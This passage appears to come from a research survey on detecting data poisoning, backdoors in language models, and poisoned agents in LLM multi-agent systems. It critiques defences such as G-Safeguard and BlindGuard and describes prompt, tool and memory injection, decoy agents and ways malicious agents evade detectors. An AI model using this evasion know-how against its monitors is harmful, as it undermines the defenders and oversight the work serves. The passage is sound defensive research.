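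Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues' own method, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It looks for a way to split the dataset D into a part B and the rest, so that a model trained on B has as much trouble as possible with the rest:

B* = the B that maximises the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

θ(B) is the model that results from training on B, and L is its loss on an example. The two constraints are that B has the same number of examples from every class and contains at least half of D. The second relies on the assumption that most of the data is clean.

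Trying every split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. It repeats this with several random seeds. It then assigns weights to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, averages them, and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images under each of 12 attack settings, and none of the images was poisoned. It also made no mistakes in tests on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Other defences worked well with the selected images. For a BadNets attack on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate to 16.42% with Meta-Sift's images, compared with 62.67% with randomly chosen ones. With I-BAU, the rates were 10.65% and 96.55%, respectively.

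Both defences did slightly better with Meta-Sift's images than with a random set of truly clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift favours images whose class stays clearly visible after cropping and blurring, and that these images help the defence reconstruct the trigger more accurately. If so, a defence can score differently on two equally clean sets of the same size, and a comparison should use the same set for every method that needs one.

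Meta-Sift can supply only a small clean set. Under one clean-label attack on the traffic signs, it remained highly accurate when selecting up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. That is enough for most defences but not for training a good model from scratch. Zeng and colleagues tried twice to disguise poisoned images from it and failed, but they leave open whether a better attack could succeed. Abad and colleagues later got uneven results with it across datasets.

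The method also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in each class and that they differ enough from clean ones to raise the loss. The second assumption may not hold for Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats, because a model trained on other cats could recognise them easily.

### Using less clean data, or none

Some defences need very little clean data. *Trap and Replace* (2022) found that its method still worked with a clean set of 2.5% of the training images, or 1,250 images for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) ran several defences with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and 23 of the tests succeeded. When the defences instead used images that the paper's method had separated out of a 10% portion of the poisoned training set, 25 succeeded. This is encouraging for defenders without a trusted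 source of clean data, but the separated images came from twice as much data, so the result doesn't show that they were as good as truly clean ones.

Defences that act during training often separate the data as they go. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al., 2023) describes them all as dividing a poisoned dataset into a clean pool and a polluted one. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data by picking out the examples that look most like backdoor examples and training the model to forget them. This method doesn't need clean data, but it assumes that the dataset is poisoned. *Trap and Replace* points out that if the dataset was never poisoned, the method makes the model forget good examples, which lowers its accuracy.

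The signs these methods use can also conflict. Meta-Sift treats an image as more likely to be clean if its score stays high after cropping, rotation and blurring. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which also selects clean examples without outside data, cites an opposite finding: when every pixel value is multiplied, the model's predictions change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. Both can be true because blurring may damage a trigger that brightening leaves intact. Defenders therefore cannot tell much from stability about whether an image is clean unless they also know how the trigger reacts to the change.

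### When the assumption is realistic

Assuming clean data is most reasonable when a defender has one narrow task and can make its own examples. A company that is about to rely on a classifier can easily afford to collect a hundred to a thousand images, and it needs labelled examples anyway to check that the model works. Making new examples is also safer than inspecting old ones. The experts in Zeng and colleagues' study could only look at finished images, but a company that took its own photographs knows that no outsider has altered them. It loses this advantage if the same supplier provides both the training data and the reference set, because one attacker could then poison both.

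A defender who downloads a model often doesn't know what its training data looked like. Abad and colleagues suggest using similar data, which helps if the model has an obvious purpose, such as reading traffic signs. It helps much less with a general language model, which people use for everything from translation to programming. From a clean set of medical questions, the defender may learn little about how the model behaves when it writes code.

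CLIP, a model that links images to text, learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the web, too many to check by hand. A defender could still write or photograph a few thousand clean examples, but they would cover only a small part of what the model has learned. Taking the reference set from the same web pages would bring back the contamination the defence is supposed to handle.

For systems of agents, clean data is easier to collect and stays useful longer when the work is repetitive. A company whose agents sort the same kinds of insurance claim every day can record clean runs on models it trusts and check now and then that the scores haven't drifted. If users bring an assistant a different task each time, the defender has no stable set of dialogues to record, and a threshold based on last month's runs may flag the wrong agents.

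## What does a defence gain from labelled examples of the attack?

A detector can learn how honest agents behave from clean recordings. A defender who also has labelled examples of attacks can train the detector to distinguish attacks from honest behaviour. The examples may be images, whole models or agents in a conversation. This is a strong prior because the defender knows something about the attack itself as well as about ordinary data.

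These marks, or attack labels, are separate from the class labels that a dirty-label attack changes. If an attacker puts a yellow square on a stop sign and labels the picture "speed limit", the class label is wrong, and the correct attack label is "poisoned". A poisoned picture in a clean-label attack gets the same attack label, even though its class label is correct.

Defenders usually get attack labels by staging attacks themselves. Someone who gives three agents hostile instructions knows which three they are, so the labels are accurate and easy to produce. Labels from real incidents are much scarcer, so the value of staged examples depends on how closely the next real attack resembles them.

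### How G-Safeguard uses attack labels

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on simulated conversations between agents running on GPT-4o-mini. For prompt attacks, which work through an agent's instructions, they combined questions with communication networks of varying density, sampled 800 combinations, and made some of the agents attackers. The questions came from CSQA (common-sense multiple choice), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On the multiple-choice questions, the attackers had to persuade the other agents to accept a supplied answer. Tool attacks came from InjecAgent, a collection of tool outputs with hidden instructions. Memory attacks followed PoisonRAG, which puts false statements into the material an agent consults.

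G-Safeguard turns each conversation into a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as links. A text model converts what each agent has written and the messages on each link into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

The graph then goes into a neural network. At every layer, the network updates an agent's numbers using the messages it receives and the numbers of the agents that sent them. From the final numbers it computes pᵢ, the probability that agent i is poisoned. Training minimises

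loss = −average of [ yᵢ × log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the attack label, 1 for a poisoned agent and 0 for a clean one. A poisoned agent with a probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.11 to the average, but one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3. The network therefore learns whatever separates the two labelled groups. That could be a general sign of poisoning, or just the way these particular attackers write.

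During a run, an agent whose outgoing links G-Safeguard has cut can still read messages but can't send any.

Wang and colleagues measure attack success as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, so the measure includes ordinary mistakes. In a chain of agents, the success rate of tool attacks reached 36.54% after three rounds, while G-Safeguard held it at about 3%. A detector trained on systems of eight agents also worked in much larger ones, reducing the success rate from 50.77% to 11.54% in a system of 65 agents.

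All of these tests used the same three kinds of attack as the training data. Wang and colleagues varied the language model, the number of agents and the layout of the network, but report no test on a kind of attack left out of training. Even with familiar attacks, the detector didn't always transfer. When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, the defended system did worse than the undefended one in all four layouts. In the star layout, where all messages pass through a central agent, the attack success rate rose from 16.67% without the defence to 25.00% with it.

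### Training on normal conversations

Miao and colleagues argue that a detector trained on labelled attacks may miss new ones. BlindGuard therefore trains only on normal conversations and creates artificial anomalies to stand in for attacks. It computes an embedding x of each agent's response, picks some agents at random, and corrupts their embeddings:

x̃ = x + α × ‖x‖ × ε ÷ ‖ε‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Dividing ε by its length leaves only a random direction. The formula moves the embedding in that direction by a fraction α of the embedding's length. All the main experiments use α = 0.8.

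A small network then combines each agent's embedding with the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole system. Training makes the resulting representations, z, similar for normal agents and different for corrupted ones. When the detector runs on a real conversation, it adds no noise. The anomaly score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1 ÷ N) × sum over all agents j of sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

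where N is the number of agents and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. An agent that differs from the rest has a high score, and BlindGuard isolates a fixed number of the highest scorers.

The artificial anomalies are a poor match for many real attackers. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original embedding. With α at 0.8, the corrupted embedding's similarity to the original is therefore about 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. The change has no particular meaning, and the formula moves each corrupted agent in a different direction. Three real attackers arguing for answer B would stay on the topic of the question and support the same answer.

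BlindGuard's formula for creating artificial anomalies draws the direction of the noise at random, although Miao and colleagues deny that the method relies mainly on undirected noise and describe the anomalies as "semantics-aware". They accept that it may miss attackers whose messages stay close to normal ones. In a case they analysed, malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. Honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style could trigger false alarms.

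The anomaly score also works only if most agents are honest and broadly agree. In the eight-agent example, suppose two agents have a similarity of 0.9 if they favour the same answer and 0.5 if they don't. With five clean agents for A and three poisoned ones for B, the average similarities, counting each agent's similarity to itself, are

clean agent: (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.76

poisoned agent: (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.66

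The three poisoned agents are less similar to the group, so BlindGuard correctly isolates them. But if two clean agents switch to B, the three agents still defending A become the less similar ones, and BlindGuard isolates them instead.

Comparing agents with the group is useful even without training. Miao and colleagues applied the anomaly score directly to the original embeddings and measured its AUC, a ranking score where 50% is chance. For memory attacks on CSQA questions, this untrained version had an AUC of 71% to 75%, depending on the layout, compared with 73% to 76% for the trained BlindGuard. Training helped more against prompt attacks, raising the AUC from 66.22% to 85.78% in the star layout, but in the randomly linked layout the untrained version did slightly better (77.78% against 75.11%).

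BlindGuard's performance also depends on the noise strength, α. In the random layout, its AUC for prompt attacks was 52.4% at an α of 0.03, 75.1% at 0.8 and 62.7% at 10. Miao and colleagues tried five values and got the best results at 0.8, but they compared them on attacked conversations, which a defender with only clean conversations couldn't do.

### More realistic anomalies and more detailed labels

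In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also train only on normal conversations, but their method, XG-Guard, creates anomalies differently. It averages the agents' representations to get a conversation's theme, then measures how far each agent is from it. To simulate an attack, it compares the agents with the theme of another, randomly chosen conversation, so the detector learns to notice agents that seem to belong to a different discussion.

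These artificial examples use real text, which is an advantage over random noise, but they still don't look much like what an attacker who stays on topic would write. Pan and colleagues also state that they assume most agents are benign. Otherwise, the theme would mostly reflect what the attackers were saying.

XG-Guard examines individual tokens as well as whole responses, so it can show which words raised an agent's score. In the published examples, it highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", and sometimes punctuation marks. Both phrases are reasonable warning signs in the attacks tested, but another attacker might use neither, and an honest agent might well write "should be accepted as accurate".

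INFA-Guard (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) needs more labels than G-Safeguard. It distinguishes the original attackers from infected agents, which start with a correct response and later switch to the attacker's. Its detector needs two labels for every agent in every round, one for whether the agent is an attacker and one for whether it is infected. Someone also has to judge whether each response is correct, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for open-ended work.

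| Method | Training conversations | Attack labels | Artificial anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | With attackers | One per agent | None |
| BlindGuard | Without attackers | None | Embeddings moved in a random direction |
| XG-Guard | Without attackers | None | The theme of another conversation |
| INFA-Guard | With attackers | Two per agent in each round | None |

The extra label addresses a problem also seen in the eight-agent example, where removing the attackers late leaves behind the clean agents they have already persuaded. INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' replies. When Zhou and colleagues dealt with the attackers but left the infected agents alone, the success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool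 attacks.

It also uses the layout of the network, on the principle that an infected agent must have an attacker or another infected agent as a neighbour. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof, but it assumes that infection comes only from neighbours. Their definition of an infected agent doesn't guarantee this, because it includes any clean agent that changes a right answer to a wrong one. An agent that made this change through its own faulty reasoning would count as infected even if all its neighbours were honest.

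### Results on familiar attacks

Pan and colleagues tested G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard on the same attacks, using agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUC, then the attack success rate after three rounds, both averaged over four layouts.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | – / 40.2% | 99.6% / 18.8% | 77.9% / 24.3% | 89.7% / 22.5% |
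| Prompt, MMLU | – / 36.8% | 99.0% / 18.2% | 83.2% / 21.7% | 93.2% / 20.6% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | – / 15.4% | 98.8% / 7.9% | 66.6% / 12.3% | 97.8% / 10.1% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | – / 41.4% | 99.4% / 7.2% | 85.8% / 15.0% | 99.2% / 7.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | – / 22.3% | 99.2% / 4.5% | 81.3% / 11.4% | 99.2% / 4.3% |
| Memory, CSQA | – / 25.1% | 95.8% / 5.4% | 74.3% / 14.4% | 93.8% / 2.1% |

With labels, G-Safeguard ranked agents almost perfectly on familiar attacks. BlindGuard had a much lower AUC but still prevented much of the harm in most tests. XG-Guard did nearly as well as G-Safeguard against tool and memory attacks, and had a lower attack success rate in the CSQA memory test. A good unsupervised design can therefore provide much of the benefit of labels, at least on these attacks.

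The claims for both unsupervised methods are somewhat stronger than the results. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUC above 80%, but its AUC exceeded 80% in only 11 of their 24 main tests. Pan and colleagues report an AUC above 90% in all settings for XG-Guard, but two of their 24 results are lower, at 87.11% and 89.78%.

Labels made more difference when the agents ran on a weaker model. Miao and colleagues tested prompt attacks on randomly linked Qwen3-8B agents answering CSQA questions. The attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time without a defence, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard. They report that BlindGuard's AUC was about the same as with GPT-4o-mini. The weaker agents were easier to persuade, so each undetected attacker probably did more damage.

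Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard but not with BlindGuard or XG-Guard. With GPT-4o-mini and randomly linked agents, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of tool attacks to 2.1%, compared with 13.1% for G-Safeguard. For memory attacks, the figures were 6.1% and 18.0%. On GSM8K, the figure was 6.7% for both methods.

These gains don't show how much the second label helps, because INFA-Guard also responds differently after it flags an agent. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the step that replaces and corrects agents hurt performance most. G-Safeguard might also do better if it replaced attackers instead of cutting their links.

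### Results on unseen attacks and systems

Miao and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer to a new attack. They trained the detectors in the prompt-attack setting and tested them on memory attacks, with CSQA questions in both. Averaged over the four layouts, G-Safeguard's AUC fell to 61%, from 95% when it had trained on memory attacks. BlindGuard's AUC was 76%, about the same as when it had trained in the memory-attack setting.

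G-Safeguard did worse on memory attacks than even the untrained anomaly score, which had an AUC of at least 71% in every layout. Training on labelled examples appears to have taught it features of the prompt attack that helped little against memory attacks. G-Safeguard still reduced the average attack success rate from about 25% to 15%, but BlindGuard reduced it to 9%.

This is good evidence that labelled detectors can depend heavily on the attack they learned from, but it covers only one change of attack, and a rival method's developers ran the test. Training on tool attacks and testing on prompt attacks, or training on two kinds of attack and testing on the third, might give a different result. BlindGuard's steadiness is also less impressive than it looks, because it had no labelled attacks to overfit to and only a small lead over the untrained score.

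Transferring a defence to larger systems seems easier. Without retraining, INFA-Guard, for example, reduced the attack success rate from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. But the larger systems were still of the same general kind, in which agents discuss a question and settle on an answer.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied several published attacks and defences to a very different system, a film recommender in which some agents represent users and others represent films. The user agents rank or rate films, and both kinds of agent update their stored descriptions after each interaction. In the main experiments, the attacker controls a quarter of each kind.

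Earlier work on multi-agent systems found that misinformation spreads further when agents have more connections. Hu and colleagues describe this finding as only partly transferable to recommendation systems. It held for the final level of contamination among film agents, but among user agents contamination rose and fell irregularly as connections increased. A detector that had learned how attacks spread through a debate could therefore look for the wrong pattern in a recommendation system. The experiments used a single dataset of film ratings, so other recommendation systems may behave differently.

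### How to tell whether a detector has learned poisoning

A high score on familiar attacks doesn't show what a detector has learned. In Wang and colleagues' prompt attacks on multiple-choice questions, the attackers were instructed to persuade the others, while the honest agents were instructed to work together. A detector could separate the two groups by looking for pushy language. To check, an evaluator could instruct some honest agents to argue just as firmly for the correct answer. If the detector flags them, it has learned to recognise persuasion rather than poisoning.

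Holding out whole attack families is a broader test of whether a defence works on attacks it wasn't trained on. A researcher with examples of prompt, tool and memory attacks can train the defence on two families and test it on the third, then repeat until each has been held out. The questions should stay the same, as they did in Miao and colleagues' test, and so should the language model, because a change in either could also lower the score. Rewording a familiar attack is a weaker test, because the agents may still behave in much the same way.

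If every poisoned agent in the training data argues for B, the detector may learn to flag anyone who argues for B, including honest agents on questions where B is correct. A fair test would vary the attacker's target, for example by training on attackers who want B or C and testing on attackers who want D. It should also include clean runs in which D is the right answer, because a detector that flags everyone who chooses D would otherwise score very well. Similarly, a detector for backdoored models that is trained on one fixed phrase may detect only that phrase.

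Shuffling the attack labels tests whether the detector's score depends on them at all. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels within each training conversation, keeping the number of poisoned agents the same, then retrains the detector and tests it against the true labels. If the score depends on the training labels, the average AUC over several shuffles should be close to 50%. If the average stays well above that, the score comes from something else, such as a built-in rule that flags whoever disagrees with the majority. A drop to 50% shows that the labels matter, but not that the detector has learned to recognise poisoning, because a detector that had learned only the attackers' wording would also drop to 50%.

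## What if the defender knows how many samples or agents are poisoned?

A detector ranks examples or agents by how suspicious they are, but the defender still has to decide how many to remove. A defender who knows the attacker count, the true number of poisoned examples or agents, can remove about that many from the top of the list. Readers can easily miss this number in the description of an experiment, but it affects both how much of an attack gets through and how many clean examples or agents the defence removes by mistake.

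### Choosing how many examples to remove

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, build the number into their method, which removes the examples in each class that lie furthest out along the direction in which the class varies most. If r(x) is the model's internal representation of an example, r̄ is the class average and v is that direction, the example's score is

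score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

The defender removes the 1.5 × ε highest-scoring examples, where ε is an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and retrains the model on the rest.

The factor of 1.5 leaves room for errors in the ranking. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned. A defender who knows this removes 375 images, which catches every poisoned one as long as no more than 125 clean images score higher than the lowest-scoring poisoned image. A defender who believes only 50 are poisoned removes 75 and leaves at least 175 poisoned images. The table assumes a perfect ranking, so real results would be worse.

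| Number believed poisoned | Images removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 175 | 0 |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,250 |

Whether 175 triggered images would keep the backdoor working depends on the attack. Guessing too high is safer, but a defender who believes 1,000 images are poisoned loses more than a quarter of the clean images in the class.

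The defender usually doesn't know which class the attacker chose, either. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 images, so applying the same budget to all of them removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. The method would remove 3,750 images even from a clean dataset.

A defender could try to estimate the number by inspecting a random sample. A sample of 100 images from the poisoned class would contain about five poisoned ones, but finding five is consistent with a true share of 1.6% to 11.3%, or roughly 80 to 560 images in the class. The estimate would also be far too low for attacks that leave the labels unchanged, because the experts in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86% of images poisoned this way.

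### Why a percentage can mislead

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, but for language models this can be a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in poisoned documents to create a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

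The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoning rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 while the attack remained about equally effective. A defender who dismissed any rate below 0.001% as harmless would have been wrong about the largest model. An evaluation at the common rate of 1% would use about 6,000 times as much poison as the attack on that model needed.

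The finding also makes it harder to set a removal budget. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold around 155 million documents. A budget of 1% would remove about 1.5 million documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. A budget of 1.5 times the number of poisoned documents would remove only 375. But if even one clean document in 100,000 scored higher than the poisoned ones, about 1,500 clean documents would rank ahead of them and fill the budget, so the defence would fail.

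These experiments used a simple backdoor and models much smaller than today's largest, so the same number of poisoned documents may not be enough for subtler behaviour or bigger models. Still, they suggest that a defender should ask how many documents an attacker could plausibly add, and that researchers should report the number of poisoned examples as well as the rate.

### Removing the k most suspicious agents

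In systems of agents, the usual version of this budget is top-k isolation, which removes the k agents with the highest suspicion scores, whatever those scores are. Two measures describe the result:

precision = poisoned agents isolated ÷ all agents isolated

recall = poisoned agents isolated ÷ all poisoned agents

In the eight-agent example, three agents are poisoned. If the defender sets k to three, precision and recall both divide by three, so they are always equal. For every poisoned agent the detector misses, the defender isolates one clean agent by mistake.

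Knowing k makes even a useless detector look partly effective. If the scores are random, each poisoned agent has a three in eight chance of being among the three highest, so recall averages 37.5%. The possible outcomes are:

| Poisoned agents isolated | Chance with random scores | Clean agents left | Poisoned agents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 54% | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
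| 3 | 2% | 5 | 0 |

Random isolation leaves a clean majority 82% of the time, but the other 18% of the time it gives the attacker a majority it didn't have at the start. On average, it cuts the number of active poisoned agents from three to just under two, which could lower the attack success rate by limiting how far their claims spread. A method that uses k = 3 therefore needs to beat both random isolation of three agents and no defence.

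Tests on clean systems can be just as misleading. If the evaluator always sets k to the true count, a clean system gets k = 0 and the defence can't raise a false alarm. If k stays at three, the defence isolates three honest agents in every clean run, a false positive rate of 37.5%. Both results depend only on k, so a perfect detector and a random one would score the same.

Even with a perfect detector, a defence makes errors if it assumes the wrong number of poisoned agents. A defence that always isolates three agents (k = 3) leaves one poisoned agent in place when there are four, and isolates a clean agent when there are only two.

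### Where BlindGuard and XG-Guard get the number

Miao and colleagues set BlindGuard's K to three because "exactly 3 agents are compromised in all test scenarios". They also say that without a budget, some of the methods they compare would flag every agent and cut all communication. A shared K of two or four would also prevent that, without giving each method the exact number of compromised agents.

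The budget may have affected the reported AUC as well. AUC normally depends on the full ranking and not on where the defender stops. If an evaluator instead calculates it from yes-or-no flags, it is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate. With eight agents, three attackers and three flags, this becomes

AUC = 0.2 + 0.8 × recall

All 24 of BlindGuard's main AUC results and all 24 of XG-Guard's match this formula for a whole number of correct flags out of 180, the number of poisoned agents there would be in 60 conversations. Neither paper states that its AUC was calculated this way, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the formula was used, an AUC of 80% means that the detector found only 75% of the attackers.

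Miao and colleagues also ran some tests without the exact count. In one, BlindGuard flagged agents whose anomaly score passed a threshold of 0.5. In another, it isolated only two agents. The undefended results in that test match those for prompt attacks on MMLU questions with three attackers, so K was probably one less than the number of attackers. The table gives attack success rates after three rounds, averaged over the four layouts.

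| Attack | No defence | K = 3 | Without the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 41.9% | 24.9% | 25.7% (threshold) |
| Memory, CSQA | 24.8% | 8.2% | 11.1% (threshold) |
| Prompt, MMLU | 37.6% | 21.8% | 27.7% (K = 2) |

The threshold worked almost as well as the true count against prompt attacks. Against memory attacks, it did much worse in two layouts: the attack success rate rose from 9.33% to 15.67% in the star and from 8.67% to 15.00% in the random network. Isolating two agents instead of three lost more than a third of BlindGuard's benefit. BlindGuard therefore doesn't depend entirely on knowing how many agents are poisoned, but its main results are somewhat better than a defender without that knowledge should expect.

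It is also unclear how a defender would choose the threshold. Under BlindGuard's published scoring formula, three of eight agents can't all score above 0.5, so Miao and colleagues presumably rescaled the scores first. A defender would need to know how they did this, and whether the threshold came from clean or attacked conversations.

They also tested a decoy, in which one poisoned agent behaves oddly to draw suspicion away from the others. In the chain, star and random layouts, BlindGuard reduced the attack success rate from 31–36% to 17–19%. But a decoy is much less useful against a defender who knows the number of attackers and isolates that many agents, because isolating the decoy still leaves room to isolate all its partners. If the defender isolated only two agents (K = 2), the decoy would be one of them and at least one partner would escape.

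In another test without an attack, the system answered 90.0% of one set of CSQA questions correctly. BlindGuard lowered this to 88.3% in the random layout and left it unchanged in the others. On a second set, accuracy stayed at 100%. Miao and colleagues don't give K for this test. If K was three, BlindGuard cut off three honest agents in every run with almost no effect on accuracy, probably because all eight agents answer the same question and any of them can answer it alone. Cutting off honest agents would do far more harm in a system where only one agent can read the customer database.

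Pan and colleagues also isolate the three highest-scoring agents in their tests of XG-Guard, to match Miao and colleagues' set-up. They mention this budget only in the paragraph on implementation. The 3 in the label "ASR@3" in their results tables is the number of discussion rounds before they measure attack success, not the number of agents isolated. They report no test on a system without an attack.

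### A threshold instead of a count

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 3 in yet another sense. It describes a defence that checks messages before agents act on them. The defence represents the agents as a graph, adds an incoming message to the recipient's state, and uses a small neural network to estimate how the message would affect the other agents. A second network, trained only on clean conversations, then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. A large reconstruction error suggests that the message would push the system into a state unlike those in the clean conversations.

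Shi and colleagues set the threshold from the errors on clean conversations:

threshold = median error + k × 1.4826 × MAD

SAIGuard uses separate thresholds for individual agents and for the whole system. The thresholds are based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), as in Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, and a parameter k that controls how strict the detector is. The tests have eight agents and three attackers, but k doesn't depend on either number. With k = 3, SAIGuard can flag no messages, three messages or all of them.

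This replaces the need for an attacker count with an assumption about clean errors. Shi and colleagues choose k = 3 because of the three-sigma rule, which applies to a bell curve. If clean errors followed one, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold. But the errors are squared distances, which often have a long upper tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, the figure would be about 5.9%. The detector also makes several comparisons per check, one for each agent and one for the system. Shi and colleagues set the thresholds using the network's training conversations, where errors are probably smaller than on new ones, which would cause more false alarms.

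In tests of k from 1 to 6, detection was most stable between 2 and 4. At lower values the defence flagged too many harmless messages, and at higher values it missed attacks. A defender who has no examples of attacked conversations could still check the false alarms at each value, but not the missed attacks.

Averaged over four kinds of attack, the attack success rate was 5.4% with SAIGuard, 16.5% with XG-Guard, 20.3% with BlindGuard and 34.6% without a defence. These differences can't be attributed to the thresholds alone, because the defences also intervene differently. SAIGuard replaces a malicious prompt before the agent acts on it, or asks an honest sender to rewrite a tampered message, while the other two cut an agent's links after it has responded. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many agents BlindGuard and XG-Guard isolated in these tests.

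### How many poisoned agents a group can tolerate

Instead of trying to identify the poisoned agents, a system can use a decision rule that works as long as there aren't too many of them. Suppose n agents vote, f of them are poisoned, and every clean agent votes for the correct answer. The correct answer has a majority if

n − f > f, or f < n ÷ 2

A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate three poisoned ones. But if one of the four clean agents mistakenly votes for the attacker's answer, the attacker wins by four votes to three. With two poisoned agents, the attacker needs two such mistakes to win.

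The calculation assumes that someone trustworthy counts the votes. Without a trusted counter, a poisoned agent can tell one agent that it votes for A and another that it votes for B. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which gave the name "Byzantine" to participants that may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different participants.

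Their argument starts with three agents, one of which sends an instruction to the other two. One receiver hears "A" from the sender, while the other receiver claims that the sender said "B". Either the sender told them different things or the other receiver is lying, and the messages look the same in both cases. Three agents therefore can't tolerate one that is Byzantine. The same is true of six agents with two Byzantine ones. If a method existed for six, three agents could use it by each playing the part of two, and would then tolerate one. In general, agreement requires

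n > 3f, or f < n ÷ 3

so seven agents can tolerate two. The limit doesn't apply if messages arrive on time and carry signatures that nobody can forge, because the receivers can then show each other what the sender signed.

The limit on poisoned agents depends on how the agents communicate. In the eight-agent example, every agent reads the same messages and the attacker can't tamper with the count, so the majority limit applies and the group can tolerate three poisoned agents as long as all the clean ones still vote for A. If the agents had to agree through private, unsigned messages, the limit would be two.

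Neither limit accounts for persuasion. Classical analysis assumes that honest participants follow the agreed procedure, but an honest language-model agent may read a poisoned argument and change its answer. Two such switches would give the attacker a majority of the eight. Agents may also share a weakness. If four of seven run on one downloaded model with a backdoor, a single poisoned file could compromise all four.

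### Voting with models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same kind of counting to protect a classifier against poisoned training data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many separate groups, and the defender trains one model on each group. The models then vote on each new input. An added poisoned example ends up in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it looks like. Replacing an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so it may affect two groups.

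Suppose the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b. At worst, each added example moves one vote from the first to the second and narrows the gap by two. The result therefore can't change after p additions if

2p < a − b

For example, a defender could split CIFAR-10's 50,000 images among 250 models, with about 200 images each. If 150 models vote "cat" and 60 vote "dog", the gap is 90, and an attacker cannot change the answer by adding 44 images. This guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so an answer that would have been wrong without the attack will still be wrong.

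Unlike Spectral Signatures, this method doesn't need an estimate of how many examples are poisoned before it runs. It calculates how many poisoned examples each answer can withstand, and the defender then judges whether that is enough. A guarantee stated as a number of examples also suits attacks like Souly and colleagues', where the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage.

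However, guaranteeing an answer against more added images requires more models, which leaves less data for each. To withstand 250 added images, the gap has to exceed 500, so the defender needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Each would train on about 100 images, and few models could learn CIFAR-10 well from so little. Levine and Feizi could guarantee half or more of their test answers against over 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

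### Can seven agents tolerate six malicious ones?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their method, CP-WBFT, keeps a group of seven agents reliable when six are malicious, which would be far beyond both limits.

In this method, each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. One agent with a confidence of 0.9 therefore beats six that agree on another answer at 0.8.

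One version of the method asks the agent how confident it is. The other trains a classifier on answers labelled right or wrong, then uses it to estimate from the model's internal state whether a new answer is correct. The second version needs labelled answers and access to the model's internal state.

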